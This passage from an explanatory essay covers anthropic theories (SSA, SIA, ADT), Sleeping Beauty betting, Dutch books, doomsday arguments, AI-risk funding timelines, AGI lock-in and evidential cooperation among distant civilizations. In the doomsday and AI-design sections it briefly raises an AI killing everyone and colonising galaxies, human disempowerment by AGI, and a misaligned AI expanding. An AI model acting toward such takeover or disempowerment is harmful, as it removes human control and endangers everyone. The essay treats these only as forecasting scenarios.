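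If he had to choose a traditional theory, Cook would rank minimal reference class SSA first, SIA second and SSA with any larger class last. His test is whether a theory can lead to the decisions that look best *ex ante*, before the agent learns about its own position, and the result depends on which decision theory it is paired with. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, while evidential decision theory also considers what the choice is evidence for, including what the agent's copies will do. Cook finds evidential decision theory more plausible, and it leads to the best *ex ante* decisions when paired with minimal reference class SSA, whereas SIA needs causal decision theory to do so.

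The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why the pairing matters. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay *x* dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. Her best policy, judged in advance, is to buy whenever *x* is below 2/3.

| Beliefs and decision theory | Probability of tails | Expected gain from buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
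| SIA, causal | 2/3 | 2/3 − *x* | $2/3 |
| Minimal SSA, evidential | 1/2 | 1 − 3*x*/2 | $2/3 |
| SIA, evidential | 2/3 | 4/3 − 5*x*/3 | $4/5 |
| Minimal SSA, causal | 1/2 | 1/2 − *x* | $1/2 |

A causal reasoner counts only the ticket on offer now. An evidential reasoner treats buying now as evidence that she also buys at the other waking, so she counts two tickets after tails. SIA already doubles the odds of tails because she wakes twice after tails, so an evidential reasoner who uses SIA counts the second waking twice.

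Because of this double counting, evidential Beauty with SIA buys every time at a price of $0.75. She loses $0.75 after heads and gains 2 × $0.25 = $0.50 after tails, an average loss of $0.125. Suppose that before she goes to sleep, a bookmaker also offers her an even bet that pays her $0.625 on heads and costs her $0.625 on tails. The bet is fair, and a tiny bonus would make her want it. Together, the bets form what philosophers call a Dutch book, because she loses $0.125 whichever way the coin falls.

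A larger reference class leads to bad bets under both decision theories. Suppose it also contains one bystander who has nothing to do with the bet and is awake once however the coin lands. Beauty's wakings then make up 1/2 of the class after heads and 2/3 after tails, so her probability of tails is 4/7. A causal Beauty buys at prices below 4/7 of a dollar, which is too cautious, and an evidential one buys at prices below 8/11, which is too generous.

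Cook recommends *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, for the general result. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), presents the result as follows. A strategy that is best in advance is always an equilibrium for both good pairings, so an agent who follows it never finds a reason to deviate along the way.

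The converse does not hold, because an agent can also settle into a worse equilibrium. Suppose pressing a button costs Beauty $1 at each waking, and she wins $10 if the coin fell tails and she pressed both times. A causal Beauty who expects not to press at the other waking expects only to lose $1 by pressing now, so she never presses. An evidential Beauty takes pressing now as evidence that she presses both times, so she presses. This somewhat supports Cook's preference for minimal SSA with evidential reasoning over SIA with causal reasoning.

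Causal reasoners also have trouble with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize untouched. The money is already in the box or not, so under causal decision theory the player should take both the box and the smaller prize. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore a way for causal reasoners to justify leaving the smaller prize. The player might be a simulation that the predictor is running, in which case leaving the prize would cause the predictor to fill the box.

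### A Dutch book against Cook's first choice

Minimal SSA with evidential reasoning has a weakness of its own. Rachael Briggs had proved that both it and SIA with causal reasoning are safe from Dutch books. But Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. In his variant, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and sees the colour of her room. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's.

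Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, at each waking in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". Waking in a white room leaves three equally likely cases, and in two of them the coin came up "opposite". Believers in SIA and in minimal SSA agree on this.

An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She would then gain 2 × 9 = 18 if the coin came up "opposite" and lose 24 if it came up "grey", for an expected gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. So she accepts, and the two bets together lose her 2 in every case. Her reasoning is mistaken because seeing a white room rules out the one case in which accepting in a black room would have hurt her.

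Someone who chooses a policy in advance avoids the trap. "Opposite" and "grey" are then equally likely, so the second bet has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. The example therefore counts against Cook's fallback theory but supports his main recommendation, which is not to update at all.

### Should beliefs depend on a decision theory?

Anthony DiGiovanni (2024, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) questions whether betting results should settle what to believe. DiGiovanni argues that an evidential reasoner who uses SIA can commit before the experiment to refusing the bad combination of bets. If she made no commitment and is already awake, she no longer faces a choice between whole policies and should act on what she now believes. The double-counting argument also depends on someone's confidence in evidential decision theory and on how much they care about their copies, and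 it would be odd for either to change their estimate of how the world is.

This is a serious objection to ranking SIA and SSA by their bets, as Cook does. It is weaker against dropping anthropic probabilities altogether, and DiGiovanni grants that he cannot call someone wrong for treating *ex ante* optimality as a basic principle. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends that principle for teams and AI agents, arguing that such an agent should judge each action by its effect on the expected outcome of the whole game. Under this principle, the agent also need not form beliefs about situations that its own strategy rules out.

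### What the decision approach still needs

An agent who never updates needs a prior that does not already contain anthropic evidence. Cook has said that assuming one can have such a prior "seems reasonable to me". That assumption is hard to meet in the aliens model, because Cook tuned his balanced prior to resemble published estimates, all made by people who knew that life had arisen on Earth.

The approach can also require people to stop updating their beliefs on evidence in the ordinary way. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a calculator that is 99% reliable reports that a mathematical statement is true. The statement had even odds beforehand, so the sensible betting odds are now 99 to 1. But suppose a vast universe contains many copies of the person, each with such a calculator, and the person cares about all their winnings. If the statement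 is true, 99 times as many copies see "true" as would see it if the statement were false. An evidential reasoner who updates on the calculator's report and also counts the copies will bet at 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. To get back to 99 to 1, she must leave her beliefs at even odds and adjust her bet only for the number of copies.

The same difficulty affects functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. *Operationalizing FDT* adopts the same remedy but describes it as philosophically suspicious. The remedy lets an agent change its beliefs by working out a proof in its head but not by reading the answer off a calculator, and the post calls this distinction arbitrary. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of functional and updateless decision theory, so the unsolved problems of those theories are relevant to ADT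 too. Cook acknowledged in 2022 that theoretical questions about these theories remain.

Selfish preferences raise a further problem. A commenter told Cook that people may want things for themselves, such as not being a Boltzmann brain, a momentary observer formed by chance. Whether this wish is met depends on who one is, which seems to bring back the need to update. The commenter also objected that, under Cook's method, people should act as if they will have the largest possible impact on the future, even when the prior odds of that are small. ADT can represent selfish agents, but it leaves open whether someone who learns which copy they are should go on caring about the others. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, another commenter considered freezing selfish values, rewinding them to an earlier state, or keeping a decision theory that looks irrational, but did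 not settle on one.

Infinite worlds are a problem for nearly everyone in this debate. Standard SIA breaks down if a world contains infinitely many copies of oneself, and total utilitarianism cannot rank actions if the total is infinite whatever one does. Cook avoids both problems by modelling a very large but finite volume. But he thinks the real universe is probably infinite, and notes that some proposed fixes to ethics stop maximising a total and are closer to averaging. The choice of fix could therefore reverse the model's conclusion about whether to act as if we are alone.

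## What follows for AI forecasts, AI design and cooperation in a large universe, 2022 to 2026

The theories that lead to different conclusions about aliens also lead to different conclusions about humanity's prospects. The two "doomsday" arguments, one based on SSA and one on SIA, lead to different predictions.

### Two doomsday arguments

The ordinary Doomsday argument depends on SSA with a broad reference class. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and that humanity will end after a total of either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If the reference class contains all humans, a birth rank near 100 billion is 1,000 times more likely in the short history. Someone who gave that history a 1% chance should then raise it to 91%. Under SIA, the chance stays at 1%, because each history contains exactly one person with any given early birth rank.

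On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called iporphyry cited the argument to cast doubt on futures containing 10⁵⁰ people. Cook replied that the assumptions iporphyry listed were equally compatible with SIA, which does not predict an early end. Iporphyry admitted to tacitly assuming SSA, but found SIA's change to the prior ad hoc and worried that it leads to infinite expectations if population has no upper limit.

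SIA also leads to a doomsday argument, which the researcher Katja Grace set out in 2010. It concerns the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly every star from producing a civilization that spreads between galaxies. The filter could lie behind us, if life rarely gets as far as we have, or ahead, if civilizations like ours rarely expand. SIA implies that most of the filter lies ahead because, as Olson and Ord later argued, more civilizations can reach our stage if fewer of them expand.

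In Cook's model, the argument amounts to dividing the prior on f_GC, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become grabby, by f_GC. If values of 1% and 50% were equally likely beforehand, they get weights of 100 and 2, and the probability that f_GC is 1% rises to 98%.

A simplified calculation shows where the division comes from. For a given f_GC, the number of civilizations in our situation is proportional to w·exp(−k·f_GC·w), where w is the chance of passing the try-once steps and k stands for everything else. If all orders of magnitude of w are equally likely, adding up over w gives

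∫ w·exp(−k·f_GC·w) dw/w = 1/(k·f_GC)

If expansion is 50 times rarer, 50 times as many civilizations like ours can arise before the sky fills up.

"Doom" here means only that nothing spreads from Earth. People could live well on this planet for a billion years and still fit the prediction. An AI that killed everyone and then colonised other galaxies would not fit it, because Cook counts such an AI as a grabby civilization. SIA Doomsday therefore lowers the probability that either humanity or a rogue AI will expand beyond Earth, and it is not evidence that AI will take over. Cook suggested splitting doom into four outcomes, depending on whether humans die out or stay on Earth, and whether much of value comes about anyway.

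A commenter on Cook's report called SIA Doomsday self-undermining, as Xu and Shulman had argued the year before in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021). Suppose an expanding civilization would simulate a trillion times as many observers like us, per galaxy, as short-lived civilizations would produce naturally. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Cook agreed, because simulations had weakened or removed the effect in his own model. For example, if each expanding civilization runs a fixed number of simulations, the number of observers like us is multiplied by f_GC, which cancels the division by f_GC.

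Another participant replied that SIA would still predict doom for *us*, since we would almost certainly be inside a short-lived simulation. If we assume we are outside one, the simulated copies no longer count and the original argument applies again. Cook accepted this but distinguished the end of a simulation, which nobody inside could really observe, from an AI turning the real Earth into paperclips. He added that a large enough universe probably also contains unsimulated copies of us, though most copies would still be doomed. Finnveden agreed and proposed a further category, in which intelligence never leaves the real Earth.

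Someone who follows ADT and values total welfare has less reason to care about any of this. On that view, the weight Cook gives a world already contains a factor of f_GC. That factor cancels the division here too, so a low chance of expansion gets no extra weight in decisions.

### AI timelines without anthropics

Cook's forecasting work does not use these arguments. In 2022 he wrote three posts about how the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, should affect charitable spending. The posts treat the date of AGI as an ordinary forecast, with no anthropic update. His "medium" timeline gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2060, which he noted was almost exactly the forecast on the website Metaculus (75% by 2059). Both forecasts are now out of date, and Cook later hoped to revise the work to account for shorter Metaculus timelines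 and lower AI risk funding.

The main post, from October 2022, calculates when funders concerned about AI risk should spend their money. It tracks their stocks of money, research and influence, given an interest rate and diminishing returns to spending. Funders have a reason to save because a "fire alarm" may at some point make it obvious that AGI is near, and they can then spend whatever they have left, possibly to greater effect. Cook nevertheless concluded that funders should be spending faster than they were, and later said he was confident in the result. The project began as a question about funding work on AI s-risks, CLR's field. A follow-up in December allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input and looked for spending policies that would work well across the range of possible values.

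The earliest of the posts, from July, applies the same thinking to charities that help people alive today. If AGI comes soon, a project whose benefits take decades loses value relative to one that works quickly. Cook also argued that shorter AGI timelines make nuclear war and pandemics less important relative to AI, because those disasters have less time to happen first.

In a later comment, Cook guessed that the single most likely outcome of AGI is human disempowerment or extinction, and that savings would probably be of little use afterwards. SIA Doomsday does not support this forecast, because a misaligned AI would probably expand.

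The aliens model could hardly improve an AI timeline, because it doesn't distinguish AGI in 2030 from AGI in 2130. It treats the step from present-day technology to interstellar expansion as instantaneous on astronomical scales. Cook calculates that if humanity expands at half the speed of light, leaving 100 years later would reduce the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019%.

### Why distant aliens might matter to AI design

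Cook thinks the results could matter today because of lock-in, even though our descendants should know far more about aliens than we do by the time they meet a grabby civilization. People may hand control of the future to an AGI, deliberately or not, and some features of the first such system may be permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) report gives the system's values, its decision theory and the commitments it chooses to make as examples. Anyone who can influence those features now might reduce the chance that this AI ends up in conflict with others, which are presumably also AIs. The report refers readers to Clifton's 2020 CLR research agenda on cooperation failures for ways to do this.

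Cook has also sketched how an agent might lock itself into fixed rules, warning that the sketch is mostly speculation. The agent begins as a learner with little self-awareness, then becomes a self-aware planner struggling with rivals, and finally commits to fixed rules and stops learning. If this sketch is right, the time to influence the agent's dealings with other civilizations is before it commits, which might be long before it meets any.

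An AI's decision theory could matter to humans as well as to aliens. In another comment, Cook considered an AI that never updates on which values it ended up with, and so reasons from a prior on which it might have had human values. Such an AI might use a small fraction of the universe to do nice things for humans, even if its actual goals were quite different. In return, the version of itself that ended up with human values would do the same for those goals.

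All of this depends on present choices having lasting effects, as Cook's decision weights assume. He grants that if the consequences of our actions disappear before expansion begins, worlds in which we expand deserve no special weight. Cook relies on lock-in to make those consequences last, and Finnveden has written separately on AGI and lock-in.

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that most of our copies may live in short-lived simulations run by superintelligent civilizations. When we help someone nearby, those copies help someone too, which multiplies the good done by short-term help many times over. Tomasik concludes that short-term help matters much more than people naively assume, but not that it beats work on the far future. Cook leaves these copies out of the decision weights.

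The number of aliens also affects how bad human extinction would be. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives, because stars burn out unused. If other civilizations will eventually occupy the same space and share our values, much of that potential would survive our extinction. If their values are bad, an expanding human civilization could matter more. An average utilitarian who bets that we are alone cannot expect others to replace us, since in that case only a civilization from Earth could use most of the space within our reach. Cook's model estimates the number of civilizations but not their values.

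### Betting on conflict or trade

Cook's main results assume that civilizations divide up space when they meet. He added two toy models showing how war or trade could change the bets.

In the first, civilizations leave one another alone with probability *p*. Otherwise, they fight over the entire future light cone, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the volume it holds. The winner gets all the space it could have reached with no neighbours, and the losers get nothing. For a total utilitarian, the stakes for each expanding copy of our civilization are

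p · #V + (1 − p) · [#V/(1 − g)] · V

Here #V is the volume that the civilization would hold in peace, V is the volume it could reach with no neighbours, and 1 − g is the share of the universe that grabby civilizations together eventually hold. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should bet that the future light cone is empty.

The reversal occurs because, when war is certain, multiplying the formula by the number of expanding copies gives the average utilitarian's weight from the main model, times V. But it seems to come largely from the way Cook calculates the chance of winning. The share 1 − g is an average over the whole universe, including regions with no civilization. Suppose we divide the universe into regions the size of our light cone, and one in 1,000 contains a grabby civilization that fills 60% of it. Then 1 − g is about 0.0006, and the calculated chance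 of winning is 0.6/0.0006, or 1,000, although a probability can't exceed 1.

If one caps the chance at 100%, war reduces the stakes much less, because the only loss is the part of the light cone that the winner is too slow to reach. The winner can reach about 61% of the light cone at 85% of light speed, and about 12% at half light speed. War in a crowded world would therefore reduce the stakes by a factor of eight at most, unless expansion is slower than half light speed. A factor of eight would not overturn the total utilitarian's weights, which are about 500 to 1 against our being alone in the observable universe.

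Cook discusses a weapon that could destroy most of what the two sides in a war were fighting over. It would trigger a collapse of the vacuum of space that spread at light speed, and a losing side might use it out of spite. In one set of example worlds, about half the universe is eventually lost even if only one intelligent civilization in 1,000 triggers a collapse. The physics is highly speculative, as Cook says.

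In the second toy model, an average utilitarian's civilization can spend resources on something another civilization wants, and in return the other civilization improves the lives of its own population. The trade is worthwhile if it produces more welfare than spending the same resources at home. Cook assumes that a fraction e^(−kx) of possible trades produce at least *x* times as much welfare as spending at home. With *k* = 1, 37% of trades produce at least as much welfare and 14% at least twice as much. With *k* = 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%.

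Without trade, an average utilitarian gives populated worlds no extra weight. But opportunities for trade grow at least in proportion to the total volume that civilizations hold. If good trades are common enough, the average utilitarian should bet on having neighbours, as the total utilitarian does. Cook acknowledges that a small *k* assumes a very large ability to influence other civilizations' resources. He also suggests that the region we can trade with may be smaller than the region we can affect, since a trading partner has to receive our message and we have to hear back.

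### Cooperation beyond causal reach

A footnote to the trade model adds that evidential or updateless reasoners may gain from civilizations they can never contact. It cites Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, hosted on CLR's website, which describes what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In a big enough universe, many distant agents face choices like ours and reason about them as we do. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account. Oesterheld argues that all participants should therefore pursue a weighted sum of their goals, and that we should try to ensure our more capable descendants do the same. This gives CLR another reason to care about an AI's decision theory, since an AI that considered only the effects of its actions would have no reason to cooperate in this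 way.

Cook lists ECL among the subjects he has worked on at CLR, but none of the posts on his Effective Altruism Forum profile focuses on it. Finnveden, who later worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has published a piece on ECL's implications.

A small example shows when ECL is worthwhile. Suppose half of all civilizations value art and half value knowledge, and each cares about its goal everywhere in the universe. A civilization can produce 10 units of what it values, or compromise and produce 8 units of that and 5 of what the other kind values. Judged by its effects alone, compromising loses 2 units of what the civilization values. But suppose that civilizations with the same goal choose alike, and that our compromising raises by Δ the probability that each civilization of the other kind compromises. The expected gain per civilization with our goal is then 5Δ − 2, which is positive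 if Δ is above 40%.

The gain from compromise depends heavily on the mix of civilizations. If the other kind is ten times as common as ours, the gain is 50Δ − 2, which is positive when Δ exceeds 4%. If it is ten times rarer, the gain is 0.5Δ − 2, which is negative for every possible Δ. The overall density of civilizations cancels out, so Cook's estimates of whether we are alone in the observable universe matter less for ECL than one might expect. A large enough cosmos contains a great many civilizations even if there is only one per thousand observable universes. Applying ECL requires estimating which kinds of civilization end up with resources and what they value. Cook's model addresses part of the first question through f_GC but does not address the second.

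The absolute number of agents whose choices are correlated with ours matters to someone who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. According to an argument called the Evidentialist's Wager, the stakes under evidential decision theory grow with this number, so even a small credence in the theory should often be enough reason to act as it recommends.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected to the wager using a problem called XOR Blackmail. A perfectly reliable predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, which will cost $1 million, or you will pay the $1,000 that the letter demands. An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any. If one house in 100 has termites, people who refuse to pay lose $10,000 on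 average, while people disposed to pay lose $10,990 because they also hand over $1,000 whenever their house has no termites. The critic concluded that a theory that gives such a clearly wrong answer deserves zero credence, in which case the wager fails because it requires at least some.

Cook answered that this standard was probably too strict. He wrote that no decision theory would keep any credence unless one limits the test to a class of fair problems, and that there is no agreed way to say which answers are wrong. The critic replied that XOR Blackmail is a fair problem, which seems right. The objection is weaker against Cook's own approach, because someone who chooses a policy before any letter arrives will refuse to pay and can still cooperate with distant agents who choose their policies in the same way.

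The remaining question is the size of Δ. If two civilizations both reach the idea of ECL but decide for unrelated reasons, one's choice is hardly evidence about the other's. Exact copies of us would choose as we do, but they share our values, so there is nothing to trade. The gains have to come from agents who reason as we do but want different things, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many there are.
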